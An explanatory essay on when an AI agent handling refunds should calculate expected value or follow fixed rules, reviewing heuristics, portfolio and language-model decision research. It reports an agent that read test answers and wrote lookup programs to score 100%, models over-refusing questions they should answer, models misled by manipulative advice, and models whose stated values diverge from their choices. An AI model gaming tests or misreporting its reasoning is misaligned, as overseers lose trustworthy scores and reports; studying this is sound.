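The psychologist Robyn Dawes made an early case for estimating less. A linear model multiplies each predictor by a weight and adds the results. The model is proper if its weights fit the data as closely as possible, and improper if they are set some other way, such as making them all equal. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) presents evidence that even improper models beat expert intuition at predictions such as a graduate student's grades.

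Harford (2026) retells one of Dawes's examples in *The surprising power of simple predictions*. It uses just two variables, subtracting how often a couple argues from how often they have sex. The result was negative for all 12 of the unhappy couples studied and positive for 28 of the 30 happy ones.

Gigerenzer and Brighton report that studies in the 1970s found weighting every cue equally almost as accurate as regression, the standard way to fit the weights, and sometimes more accurate. But the researchers in those studies fitted regression to half of the data and tested it on the other half, and didn't test equal weights the same way. In 1999 Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein gave both methods the same test on 20 tasks, such as judging which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. Regression fitted the known data best, but equal weights (or "tallying") predicted new data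 more accurately on average.

An even simpler rule did better still. Called take-the-best, it works in three steps:

1. Look at the clues one at a time, starting with the one that has most often been right.
2. Stop at the first clue that distinguishes the two options.
3. Choose the option which that clue favours.

To judge which of two cities is larger, for example, take-the-best might stop after finding that only one of them has a major-league soccer team. It used an average of 2.4 clues in the 20 comparisons, while regression and tallying used 7.7. Clues in real data overlap, and the more complicated methods estimate how. Take-the-best ignores the overlap, so it doesn't have to estimate many numbers from a few cases.

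These results depend on the environment. According to early work that Gigerenzer and Brighton cite, tallying does well when the clues together explain no more than half of the variation in the outcome, there are ten or fewer cases per clue, and the clues overlap. Gigerenzer and Brighton also constructed an artificial environment in which take-the-best had no bias but still did worse than a version that took the overlap between clues into account. They conclude that no heuristic is good or bad in itself and that it is more useful to ask where each one works.

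### Equal division against optimized portfolios

The best-known comparison between a rule and a calculation comes from finance. In 1952 Harry Markowitz worked out how to divide money between assets for an investor who cares only about the average return and how much returns vary. His method needs estimates of each asset's expected return and of how every pair of assets moves together. The alternative is the $1/N$ rule, which puts an equal share into each of the $N$ assets and requires no estimates. Gigerenzer and Brighton note that Markowitz used equal division for his own retirement savings.

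*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared dividing money equally among assets with 14 optimizing models on seven datasets. Several of the models were designed to cope with errors in the estimates. None of the 14 was consistently better than equal division on return relative to risk, the guaranteed return an investor would accept in exchange for the portfolio, or the amount of trading needed.

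Their earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), explains what goes wrong with an example. Two assets each have a true expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, and they move almost in step, with a correlation of 0.99. They are interchangeable, so the best split is half and half. Now suppose the investor estimates the first return at 9%. In Markowitz's formula, when the volatilities are equal, the two shares are in proportion to

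$$9-0.99\times 8=1.08\qquad\text{and}\qquad 8-0.99\times 9=-0.91$$

Scaled to add up to 100%, the weights become 635% and −535%. Because of a one-point error, the investor would borrow and sell more than five times their wealth in one asset to buy the other. An optimizer searches for such differences, so it is prone to the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the highest estimate to be too high.

The basic Markowitz method requires estimating 350 numbers for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated how many months of returns it would need before investors could expect it to beat equal division. Using figures typical of the US stock market, they got about 3,000 months for 25 assets and more than 6,000 for 50. Investors typically use 60 or 120. In simulations, the models designed to handle estimation error also needed very long records.

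In *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, Collins quotes the popular claim that complex methods need five hundred years of data to beat an equal split, and warns that the research behind it is messier. The five-hundred-year figure applies to the basic optimizing method with 50 assets. DeMiguel and colleagues expected optimizing to win when the record is long, there are few assets, and the best portfolio is much better than an equal split. They said they were using the equal split as a benchmark that any more complex method should have to beat, not recommending it.

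### How far these results can be trusted

One objection is that people often pick the winning rule after seeing the results. There are so many possible rules of thumb that one of them is likely to do very well on any given dataset. A builder who tries fifty price limits on last year's refund claims and keeps the best has estimated a number from data, just as a regression does, and the limit will probably do less well next year. The objection doesn't apply when the rule was in use before the test. In one study that Gigerenzer and Brighton describe, experienced retail managers already treated customers as inactive if they hadn't bought anything for nine months. When researchers tested that rule against a more sophisticated statistical model, the rule predicted better.

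Selection can also bias comparisons against rules, because researchers who invent a new portfolio method can test it on whichever datasets suit it. To guard against this, Bowei Li (2016) compared equal division with 13 methods that were supposed to beat it, using many datasets.

The result also depends on which strategies equal division is compared with. Kirby and Ostdiek (2012), in *It's All in the Timing*, argue that equal division did better largely because DeMiguel and colleagues focused on portfolios with a high risk of estimation error. They describe simple active strategies that outperform equal division. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the original comparison and found that the optimizing strategies still didn't systematically beat equal division.

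A more basic objection is that a good statistician wouldn't use an unconstrained model on so little data. Ridge regression, for example, pulls all the weights toward zero by penalizing large ones. This adds some bias but often removes more variance, and Gigerenzer and Brighton themselves cite it as a method that can outperform unbiased ones. In the portfolio study, the optimizer with the best return relative to risk didn't use expected returns and couldn't bet against any asset. It didn't do significantly better than equal division, but it did far better than the unconstrained optimizers.

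This objection seems right. The results show that a method should estimate only as much as its data can support, not that rules beat calculation in general. A rule of thumb is the method that estimates least. This still weakens the case for the refund agent's calculation. Even with ten years of returns, the optimizers couldn't consistently beat an equal split, and the agent had no data behind its original 10% chance of a false claim.

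### What a fixed rule misses

Rules fail when the right choice depends on something they ignore. In the refund example, handing over a claim costs $14, so the agent should pay at once whenever the chance of a false claim times the price is less than $14. If the agent uses 10% for every claim, this is the same as a price limit of $140. The shop could put that limit in the instructions and save the tokens used on the calculation. With the other costs fixed, calculating case by case helps only if the chance of a false claim varies and the agent can tell which claims are riskier.

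Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, tested whether language models can make use of such differences. Six models from 2024 (two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) took three sets of multiple-choice questions: MedQA, from medical licensing exams; MMLU, which covers 57 subjects; and GPQA, graduate-level science. Every question had four options. A model gained points for a correct answer, lost points for a wrong one and got 0 for refusing. If a correct answer earns $s_{\mathrm{cor}}$ and a wrong one earns the negative amount $s_{\mathrm{inc}}$, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above

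$$p^*=\frac{-s_{\mathrm{inc}}}{s_{\mathrm{cor}}-s_{\mathrm{inc}}}$$

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong one scores −8, and a refusal scores 0. With this payoff, written (1, −8), a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 89%. The threshold is 80% at (1, −4), 20% at (4, −1) and 11% at (8, −1). A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model should never refuse with the last two payoffs.

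Wu and colleagues gave the models four kinds of prompt. The simplest asked for an answer without mentioning points or refusing. The second stated the payoffs and allowed the model to refuse. The third also told the model to answer, estimate its confidence and weigh the expected values, all in one reply. The fourth split these three steps into separate calls, passing the result of each to the next. The scores below are averages for the six models, where 1 means every answer was correct and refusing every question would score 0.

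| Questions and payoffs | Answers everything | Told the payoffs, one call | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (1, −8) | −0.62 | −0.57 | −0.16 |
| MedQA (1, −4) | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| MedQA (4, −1) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| MedQA (8, −1) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| MMLU (1, −8) | −0.41 | −0.36 | 0.01 |
| MMLU (1, −4) | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| MMLU (4, −1) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| MMLU (8, −1) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
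| GPQA (1, −8) | −3.66 | −3.47 | −1.31 |
| GPQA (1, −4) | −1.59 | −1.52 | −0.94 |
| GPQA (4, −1) | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| GPQA (8, −1) | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Telling the models the payoffs made little difference. Listing the three steps in a single prompt didn't reliably help either. Splitting the steps into separate calls helped a lot whenever mistakes were heavily penalized. With payoffs of (1, −8), it raised the average score from −3.47 to −1.31 on GPQA and from −0.57 to −0.16 on MedQA.

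But both of those scores are still below 0, so refusing every question would have done better. A model can also move from −3.47 toward 0 by refusing more questions at random. The stronger evidence for calculation comes from MedQA and MMLU at (1, −4). Refusing at random would give an average between 0 and the score for answering everything, and the separate calls scored above that whole range, so the models must have been refusing questions they were more likely to get wrong. At these payoffs, all six models beat both fixed rules on MMLU, and four of the six did on MedQA.

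When the penalty for mistakes was low, the best policy was to answer every question. The separate calls lost points because the models still refused some questions. Wu and colleagues recommend not offering a refusal option in such cases. A builder can identify these cases in advance by checking whether the chance of guessing correctly (25% here) exceeds the break-even probability (20%), so the agent never needs to do the calculation.

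It's less clear how much of the improvement came from calculating expected values. With separate calls, the models wrote out the calculation in only about half of their answers. GPT-4o mini did so in under 2% of its MedQA answers, yet its score at (1, −8) rose from −0.79 to −0.08. It seems to have become more cautious in general, because its score on GPQA at (4, −1), where caution is a mistake, fell from 0.25 to 0.12. The separate calls may also have improved the confidence estimates. When the model estimated its confidence, it saw only the letter of its answer. In a side experiment, its estimates were less accurate when it could also see the argument it had written.

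In one output that Wu and colleagues reproduce, a model was 95% confident in its answer, with a payoff of 1 for being right and −8 for being wrong. It declined to answer because it decided, without doing the arithmetic, that the possible loss outweighed the possible gain. The expected value of answering was 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55, so it should have answered.

### Gambles are easier than questions

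Wu and colleagues also tested the models' skill with expected values separately from the rest of the task. They replaced the questions with 100 versions of a gamble under the same payoffs, in which the model could pick one of four boxes or doors, one of which hid a prize, or refuse. At (0, −1), where a correct answer earns nothing and a wrong one loses a point, answering is never better than refusing. The models refused 93–99% of these gambles, but only 6–42% of real GPQA questions with the same payoffs.

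Overconfidence can't explain this, because a model can tell that there is nothing to win without estimating its chances. The models could weigh payoffs when that was the whole task, but they mostly answered anyway when they also had a science question to solve. The two reasoning models in the study, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, had a similar problem. On GPQA at (1, −8), they scored −1.74 and −1.41 when told the payoffs in one call, and −0.52 and −0.23 with separate calls.

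Newer reasoning models are good at gambles with stated odds. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, asked 20 models and 360 people to choose between pairs of gambles, and compared their choices with those of an imaginary agent that always takes the higher expected payoff. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose much as this agent did, with correlations between 0.86 and 1, while conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had correlations below 0.5. The correlation for people was 0.14, but gambles of this kind tend to lead people away from expected value.

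Conversational models also changed their choices when the same two gambles appeared in a different order, or when the prompt described them as losses instead of gains, while reasoning models hardly changed theirs. Ge and colleagues compared related open models and traced the difference mainly to training in mathematical reasoning.

Sometimes the prompt gave a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs instead of the odds, which is closer to what an agent sees in a log. With these lists, all the leading models moved further from the highest expected payoff. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro and very large for the conversational models. Most of the open reasoning models, which are smaller, also got much worse. A builder can largely avoid this by having ordinary software count the outcomes and give the model the resulting percentages.

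Most models' choices were closer to expected value when they were asked for a one-sentence reason than when they were asked for none, but asking for a mathematical justification often helped less than asking for a single sentence. Telling a conversational model to show its working is therefore not a reliable way to get a sound calculation. The experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles, so the effects may differ in size for other decisions.

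Expected value is harder to calculate when the odds are unknown. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, followed expected value closely when it knew the odds. But when offered a choice between a known 50% chance of winning and an unknown one, it strongly preferred the known chance, even though the prompt gave no reason to think the other was worse. The model also almost never gambled, however good the gamble, when the prompt told it to feel afraid. This sensitivity to the prompt could be a risk for a refund agent, which reads text written by customers, some of whom would like to influence its choices.

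### Agents that can judge advice but follow it anyway

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.5, with an adviser that tried to help them in some runs and mislead them in others. The adviser was another model, GPT-5, which knew the right answer. The agents had three kinds of task: finding a safe download among real websites, some of which carried viruses; choosing the best of four online listings, one of which was a scam; and picking which of four code changes to merge into a program with a security hole.

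Without advice, the agents succeeded about 71% of the time. Helpful advice raised this to 91%, and harmful advice cut it to about 31%. Yet when Robinson and colleagues asked the agents to rate the suggested action from −1 to 1 before acting, they rated harmful suggestions −0.47 on average and helpful ones 0.54. The agents could make a useful estimate of the action's value but mostly didn't use it unless someone asked.

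Robinson and colleagues then built software, which they call a vigilance harness, to make the agents use these ratings. It makes three separate calls to the model. One identifies the action that the adviser is suggesting, one rates that action without seeing the adviser's arguments, and one chooses an action as if there had been no advice. The software also keeps a score $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for how far to trust the adviser, starting at 0.5. After a rating $v$, it updates the score:

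$$\lambda_{\text{new}}=\lambda+0.5\,|v|\,(P-\lambda)$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the adviser is helpful. The software calculates it from the old score and the new rating using Bayes' rule. For the first suggestion, $P$ is $(1+v)/2$. If the adviser and the agent disagree, the agent follows the advice only when the adviser's score is higher than the agent's own success rate at such tasks.

When the advice was harmful, the harness raised the agents' success rate by 36.4 percentage points. A warning in the prompt that the advice might be manipulative raised it by 18.1 points. But both made the agents worse at using good advice, by 17.2 points for the harness and 15.6 for the warning.

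Based on these averages, an agent with the harness succeeded about 67% of the time with a harmful adviser and 74% with a helpful one. An agent that ignored all advice would have succeeded about 71% of the time in both cases, so the harness did little better than that rule. This is because, under the formula, a typical helpful suggestion, rated 0.54, raises the adviser's score from 0.5 to only 0.57. In a task with a single decision, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time on its own would follow contrary advice only if it rated the suggestion above about 0.89. A less capable agent would listen more and could gain more from a good adviser. The experiment had only 24 tasks, so differences this small could also be due to chance.

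When an AI agent handles refunds, a customer can manipulate its expected value calculation if the agent bases its probabilities on the customer's own message. Customers can also exploit a fixed rule. If they discover a $50 limit for automatic refunds, they can send in claims for $49. The safest inputs for either method are ones the customer can't change, such as the price in the order record or the number of refunds the account has already had.

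### Conditions that favour each method

Few decisions meet all the conditions for one method, and the table below doesn't include a formula for weighing those conditions against each other. If the shop has past claims with known outcomes, it can test both methods on claims it didn't use to set up either one and compare the losses. A builder might also keep a rule for safety reasons even if calculation does better on average.

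| Condition | Favours calculation | Favours a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Known odds | The case states the odds, or they come from plenty of records | The agent would have to invent the odds, or estimate many figures from few cases |
| Repeated decisions with feedback | Results come back often enough to show that the agent gives higher probabilities to riskier cases | Mistakes stay hidden, or there is only enough feedback to set one number, such as a price limit |
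| Stakes that vary between cases | The break-even probability changes from case to case, and the agent's probabilities often fall on either side of it | The stakes are similar each time, or so one-sided that the same choice is always best |
| Comparable units | All the important outcomes convert easily into one unit, such as dollars | There is no agreed exchange rate, as between the cost of a review and a child's injury |
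| A tested rule | Calculation has beaten the best available rule on new cases, or the case is unlike those used to test the rule | The rule has matched or beaten calculation on new cases, and the builder chose it before seeing those results |
| An adversary | The inputs come from records that the adversary can't alter | The adversary supplies the evidence or the arguments, and the rule depends on a fact they can't fake |
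| Time | Delay costs little, and the result could change the choice | The value of computation is negative, because waiting costs more than a better choice would gain |

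## Judging where the numbers come from

The figures in the refund calculation ranged from a price in the order record to a fraud rate the agent made up, but the calculation didn't account for how reliable each one was. A builder should judge the reliability of each figure before using it. The table below lists kinds of figures, roughly from most to least reliable.

| Where the figure comes from | Example |
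|---|---|
| Measured in this case | The order record shows that the headset cost $120 |
| A record of similar cases | Staff investigated 2,000 past claims and found 200 of them false |
| A tested model | Fraud-scoring software gives this claim a 7% chance of being false, and its scores matched the results on claims its makers hadn't used to build it |
| Elicited from a language model with a known track record | The agent says 10%, and staff have compared several hundred of its earlier estimates with the results of investigations |
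| Elicited from a language model without a track record | The agent reads the claim and says 10%, and nobody has ever checked its estimates |
| Invented | The agent needs a figure to finish its calculation and writes 10% |

This order has exceptions. A record of three claims is less reliable than a well-tested model, and a track record may show that an agent's estimates are useless.

An untested estimate and an invented number look identical on the page. In both cases the model writes "10%" and can give a sensible reason if asked. But the estimate may reflect something the model learned about retail fraud in training, while the invented number reflects nothing about fraud. Precise figures also tend to look credible whatever their basis. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six models criticised a source's statistics when they reviewed its claim by itself. But when they compared sources, adding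 impossible statistics to a source increased its influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones.

### Checking a figure

The simplest check is to ask for the source, open it, and confirm that the number there measures what the claim says it does. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, hand-labelled 256 numerical claims in papers written by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A check that only looked for the number in the files accepted 87–95% of these.

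*NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in agents that read company filings. When asked how many shares of the games company Take-Two the Point72 group held at the end of 2022, GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number is in the filing, but it is the holding of one firm in the group, and the whole group held 2,854,645 shares. Correct numbers with the wrong meaning made up between 67.5% and 81.8% of the failing claims for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

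For each number, Zhu and colleagues record the passage it came from, what it refers to, and whether the agent copied or calculated it. A refund agent could keep a similar record. If it records "10%, copied from 2,000 investigated claims, all products, last year", staff can see that the rate is not specific to headsets.

A figure that fails the check may still be right. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker that tests whether the words around a number point to the right result. Human reviewers could trace 78 of the 85 numbers it approved, but they could also trace most of those it didn't.

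If a number has no source, the builder can ask for it again in different words. An agent that gives a 10% chance that a claim is false should give a 90% chance that it is true. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) applies this check to simulated opinions. The agent's overall estimate should also match what its other estimates imply. Suppose it gives a 5% chance that the photograph is fake, a 90% chance that the claim is false if the photograph is fake, and a 6% chance that the claim is false if the photograph is real. The overall chance that the claim is false is then 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.06, or about 10%, so an agent that says 20% has contradicted itself. The models in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* usually failed this kind of test by much more than a statistical model trained on the true probabilities did.

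Some changes to a prompt affect a model's answers more than others. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026), ordinary paraphrases left the probabilities mostly stable, but reordering the information changed them more. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) reports that models contradicted their own advice in about 7% of comparisons when they saw the same prompt again, and in 34% when one prompt described the odds as gains and the other described the same odds as losses.

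When a model is asked for the same probability several times, each request should start a new conversation. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, repeatedly had two models write out their reasoning about a case and then state a probability. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from which reasoning the model happened to write. Five answers that follow the same reasoning will therefore agree more than five answers that each follow new reasoning. The procedure in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* avoids this by asking five times in separate conversations and averaging the answers. Its prompt gives the evidence but leaves out the possible actions and payoffs, so they can't influence the estimate.

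An agent that gives 10% as its estimate for everything will pass most of these tests, so the builder also needs to compare its estimates with something outside the agent. One option is a base rate, meaning how often claims of this kind are false. If the base rate is 10% and the agent estimates 45%, it should be able to name something unusual about the claim, such as an account opened that morning. This comparison also helps when an agent estimates its own chance of success, which it tends to overestimate.

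The best check is to score many estimates against outcomes. Suppose 10 out of 100 claims for $120 headsets are false. Agent A gives every claim a 10% chance of being false. Agent B gives 20 of the claims a 40% chance, and 8 of those are false. It gives the other 80 a 2.5% chance, and 2 of those are false. Both agents are perfectly calibrated, because their probabilities match how often the claims turn out false. But only agent B shows discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the claims that are false.

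With the costs in the refund table, agent A pays every claim at once and loses the shop 10 × $120 = $1,200. Agent B hands over 20 claims at $14 each and pays the rest, for a loss of $280 + $240 = $520. Agent B also does better on a common score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for a false claim, 0 for a true one). Lower is better, and agent B scores 0.0675 against agent A's 0.09, although a builder who checked only calibration would see no difference between them.

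### What an untested estimate is worth

Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OPENESTIMATE*, measured how much information language models' estimates contain. They needed questions with known answers that the models were unlikely to have read, so they filtered three large datasets, on salaries, company funding and health, by randomly chosen conditions. This gave them 178 statistics, such as the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a blood mercury level within a certain range. The models had to give a probability distribution for each statistic, which showed how certain they were as well as their best guess.

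Renda and colleagues compared the models' guesses with estimates from a few real cases drawn at random. By average error, most models' guesses were no better than estimates from five cases, and some were much worse. The table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from April 2025, came closer to the truth than the estimates from real cases. It also shows how often adding the model's estimate to those cases gave a better answer than the cases alone.

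| Dataset | Model beats 5 cases | Model beats 30 cases | Adding the model to 5 cases helps | Adding the model to 30 cases helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries (Glassdoor) | 37.0% | 8.7% | 71.4% | 70.5% |
| Company funding (PitchBook) | 50.8% | 50.8% | 69.6% | 81.6% |
| Health (NHANES) | 74.3% | 37.8% | 70.4% | 50.4% |

The model's guesses about salaries were poor, but they still usually improved an estimate based on real salaries. The exception was health, where the model's guesses did not improve an estimate based on 30 real cases. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because the estimates made without it started from almost no assumptions. A shop that knows its overall rate of false claims has a better starting point.

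Every family of models also tended to overestimate. The models' stated certainty was a good guide to their accuracy on the health questions but not a reliable one on the other two datasets. Changing the prompt, the randomness of the output or the amount of reasoning made little difference.

An elicited estimate is therefore weak evidence, but it has some value. Suppose the refund agent's estimates are also worth about five investigated cases, an assumption the shop would have to test. If the agent estimates that 20% of headset claims are false, that counts as one false claim in five. If staff have investigated 45 headset claims and found 4 false, adding the agent's estimate makes 5 in 50, which raises the rate from 8.9% to 10%. The estimate would barely change the rate if staff had investigated 1,000 claims. If they had investigated none, the shop would have only the agent's estimate, and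 five cases are too few to settle the decision, since even 20 can put the rate on the wrong side of the break-even point.

### Testing estimates against exact probabilities

In real data, a company either defaults on its debts or doesn't, so the outcome doesn't show whether a forecast of 12% was right. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) solved this by inventing worlds whose rules they knew. In one of these, a company defaults when its resources fall short of its obligations. The model reads a short memo that gives some facts and omits others, such as the company's cash reserves. Dai and colleagues know the probability of every combination of hidden facts, so they can calculate the exact probability of default by adding up the probabilities of the combinations that lead to it. For one healthcare company, it was 12.3%. A second world uses the same method for whether a journal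 accepts a paper.

They scored each stated probability $q$ against the true probability $p$ with

$$D=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

This score is zero when the estimate matches the true probability and grows as they move apart. If the true probability is 10%, an estimate of 20% scores about 0.04, while an estimate of 1% scores 0.14, because nearly ruling out something that does happen is a worse mistake.

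Each of 16 recent models received 25 example memos with their outcomes, then estimated probabilities for new ones. GPT-5.6 Terra was the most accurate on peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the most accurate on credit risk. Half of the models were "decision models", a new kind that returns a probability directly and is usually much cheaper. These offered many of the best combinations of price and accuracy, and more expensive models weren't consistently more accurate.

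Dai and colleagues then varied the number of examples for two of the models. On credit risk, more examples helped both. On peer review, going from no examples to 50 improved the average score of Jev, a decision model, from 0.248 to 0.203, where lower is better. GPT-5.6 Luna got worse, going from 0.199 to 0.411. The benchmark's published figures imply that ignoring the memos and always stating the overall acceptance rate of 24.1% would score about 0.36, which is much worse than Luna's score with no examples but better than its score with 50.

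This limits what a track record can show. Even if the shop has tested its agent's estimates thoroughly, the results may no longer apply once somebody adds 50 past claims to the instructions. A good record on credit risk is also weak evidence that the agent's estimates will be good for peer review or refunds.

*ProbabilityBench* also shows two ways that scores can mislead. When Dai and colleagues checked calibration within many subgroups, even the true probabilities looked somewhat miscalibrated, because each subgroup had a limited number of outcomes. When they let an agent read the test answers, it often wrote programs that looked them up and scored 100%, but those programs were less accurate than the best possible predictor when judged against the true probabilities. A shop should therefore keep the claims it uses for scoring where the agent can't read them.

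### Whether the agent acts on what it says

An agent could state a good probability and then ignore it. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* describes two tests for this that don't require knowing what the agent values. The researchers gave GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout four kinds of medical cases. They asked each model for the probability that the patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

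The sufficiency test checks whether the stated probability includes everything the model knows that bears on the decision. Take all the claims for which the refund agent says 10%. If the ones it hands over turn out false more often than the ones it pays, the agent must have noticed something that it left out of the 10%. In symbols, the action $a$ should be independent of the truth $\theta$ once we know the stated probability $p$:

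$$a\perp\theta\mid p$$

All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed this test, though often by a small margin. Knowing the model's action as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by about 15% on average for Llama, and by about 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning.

The monotonicity test checks whether, as the stated probability of illness rises, the model shifts towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed, six gave no clear result, and one, Llama on children with fever, failed. Both tests are necessary because an agent that states random numbers and acts at random would pass the sufficiency test. An agent that passes both could still be misreporting its beliefs if it is sophisticated enough to do so consistently.

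Smolin and Wilder got stronger results with a broader test. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, working out who is the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they used 16 prompts, three asking how likely something was and 13 asking for a decision. They then looked for a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, that could explain all 16 responses. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

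$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{1-P(\text{yes})}=\alpha+\beta\ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each prompt and $\beta$ is positive. A stronger belief then always makes "yes" more likely, and a large $\beta$ means that the model switches sharply from no to yes at some threshold.

Smolin and Wilder inferred $z$ from the answers about likelihood and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80–95% of the time. In the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. Weaker models were much less predictable.

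The experiment also presented the same decision in three forms: a rule to screen a patient whenever the chance of disease is at least a third, a statement that a missed case is twice as bad as a needless screening, and a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise. Weaker models often bet only at a higher probability. The strongest models showed little of this tendency, and GPT-5.6 Terra came close to following the threshold in its instructions.

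So a builder who uses a strong model can often assume it will act on the probability it states, but that probability may still be wrong. An agent might consistently estimate that 1% of claims are false and, acting on that estimate, pay every $120 claim without review. If 15% of the claims are actually false, the shop loses an average of $18 per claim, when it could have had each one reviewed for $14.

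*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) presents a method for scoring how closely an agent's choices follow expected utility, from choosing at random to always taking the best option by its own beliefs and values. The method needs no answer key, so it is useful for tasks like sorting insurance claims, where experts disagree. But Helzner points out that a fully consistent agent can still disagree with a correct key.

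### Invented values

The values in a calculation can be invented as easily as the probabilities. The shop could estimate the $200 of future profit from its sales records, but other values can't be checked against any record. If the agent writes that annoying an honest customer is "worth −30", no investigation will show that the value should have been −50, because the value depends partly on what the shop's owners care about.

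An agent's choices may also imply different values from the ones it states. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* shows how to compare them, using the same four kinds of medical case. If the probability of illness is $p$, the expected costs of the three options are

$$\text{diagnose: }(1-p)\,c_{FP}\qquad \text{rule out: }p\,c_{FN}\qquad \text{defer: }c_{D}$$

where $c_{FP}$ is the cost of a false alarm, $c_{FN}$ the cost of a missed illness and $c_D$ the cost of deferring. The researchers asked each model for its probabilities and, separately, for its decisions. They then found the cost ratios that best explained the decisions, and asked the model what ratios it was using.

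The ratios that the models reported accounted for only 24–60% of their decisions, depending on the model and how the researchers asked. The inferred ratios accounted for 61–82%, partly because the researchers chose them to fit the decisions. Even so, the ratios that GPT-5 with minimal reasoning reported matched only about a quarter of its choices, too few to be useful as an explanation.

A builder can infer the refund agent's values in a similar way. Suppose the agent starts sending $120 claims for review when the chance that they are false reaches 5%, instead of 11.7%. It may be counting a successful fraud as a loss of $280, since 5% of $280 is $14, the cost of a review. Or it may be counting a review as costing only $6, since 5% of $120 is $6. That is the staff cost alone, so the agent may have ignored the customers who leave because of the wait. The builder can't tell from these choices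 which explanation is right. Helzner also found in simulations that a realistic number of choices wasn't enough to learn much about beliefs and utilities separately.

Models only partly follow the values they are told to use. When prompts in the revealed-preference study specified the costs, the models' choices usually moved in the right direction, but often changed too little or too much. The cost ratios implied by GPT-5's choices moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning.

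Supplying a better probability also made some models defer less. They had deferred almost every time without a probability in the prompt, but became more decisive when given one, even their own earlier estimate, as if the penalty for deferring had risen. A builder who gives the refund agent a well-tested fraud score may therefore change how readily it hands claims to staff. One way to avoid this is to have the shop's managers set the values and ordinary software compare the options, so that the model supplies only the probability.

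## Calculating without magnifying the errors

Ordinary software does arithmetic reliably, but correct arithmetic can still turn small input errors into a large error in the decision. This can happen when an agent picks the best of many options, multiplies several guesses together, takes a gamble that is worthwhile only if the agent is almost certainly right, or weighs a tiny chance of an enormous outcome.

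### Picking the best of many estimates

Suppose the refund agent compares ten ways to settle the headset claim, such as a full refund, a repair, a replacement or a voucher. Each would actually cost the shop $13. The agent's estimates are right on average, but each has a standard error (the typical size of the error) of $5. The agent picks the option that looks cheapest, which is usually one whose cost it has badly underestimated. On average, that option appears to cost only about $5.30.

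Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, illustrate the effect with three options whose true values are all 0 and whose estimates have a standard error of 1. On average, the best-looking option appears to be worth 0.85. With ten options the figure is 1.54, and with thirty it is about 2. A language model can list thirty options almost as easily as three, but the longer list only increases the overestimate of the best-looking option.

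The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. If the true values of three options are one standard error apart, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.54 standard errors on average, and it is the best option 73% of the time. If they are three standard errors apart, the average shortfall is 0.07 standard errors, and the chosen option is the best 98% of the time. The original paper understated the curse, giving 0.22 instead of 0.54 for the first case, because of a simulation error that Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

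When all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, and the agent's only mistake is expecting too much from it. When some are less reliable than others, the agent can also choose the wrong option. A reader's comment on Luke Muehlhauser's article *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box certainly contains 50 coins. The labels on the other nine may be wrong by as many as 19 coins, and the highest label is 60. All nine actually contain 45, so anyone who trusts the labels gets five fewer coins than they would have from the first box.

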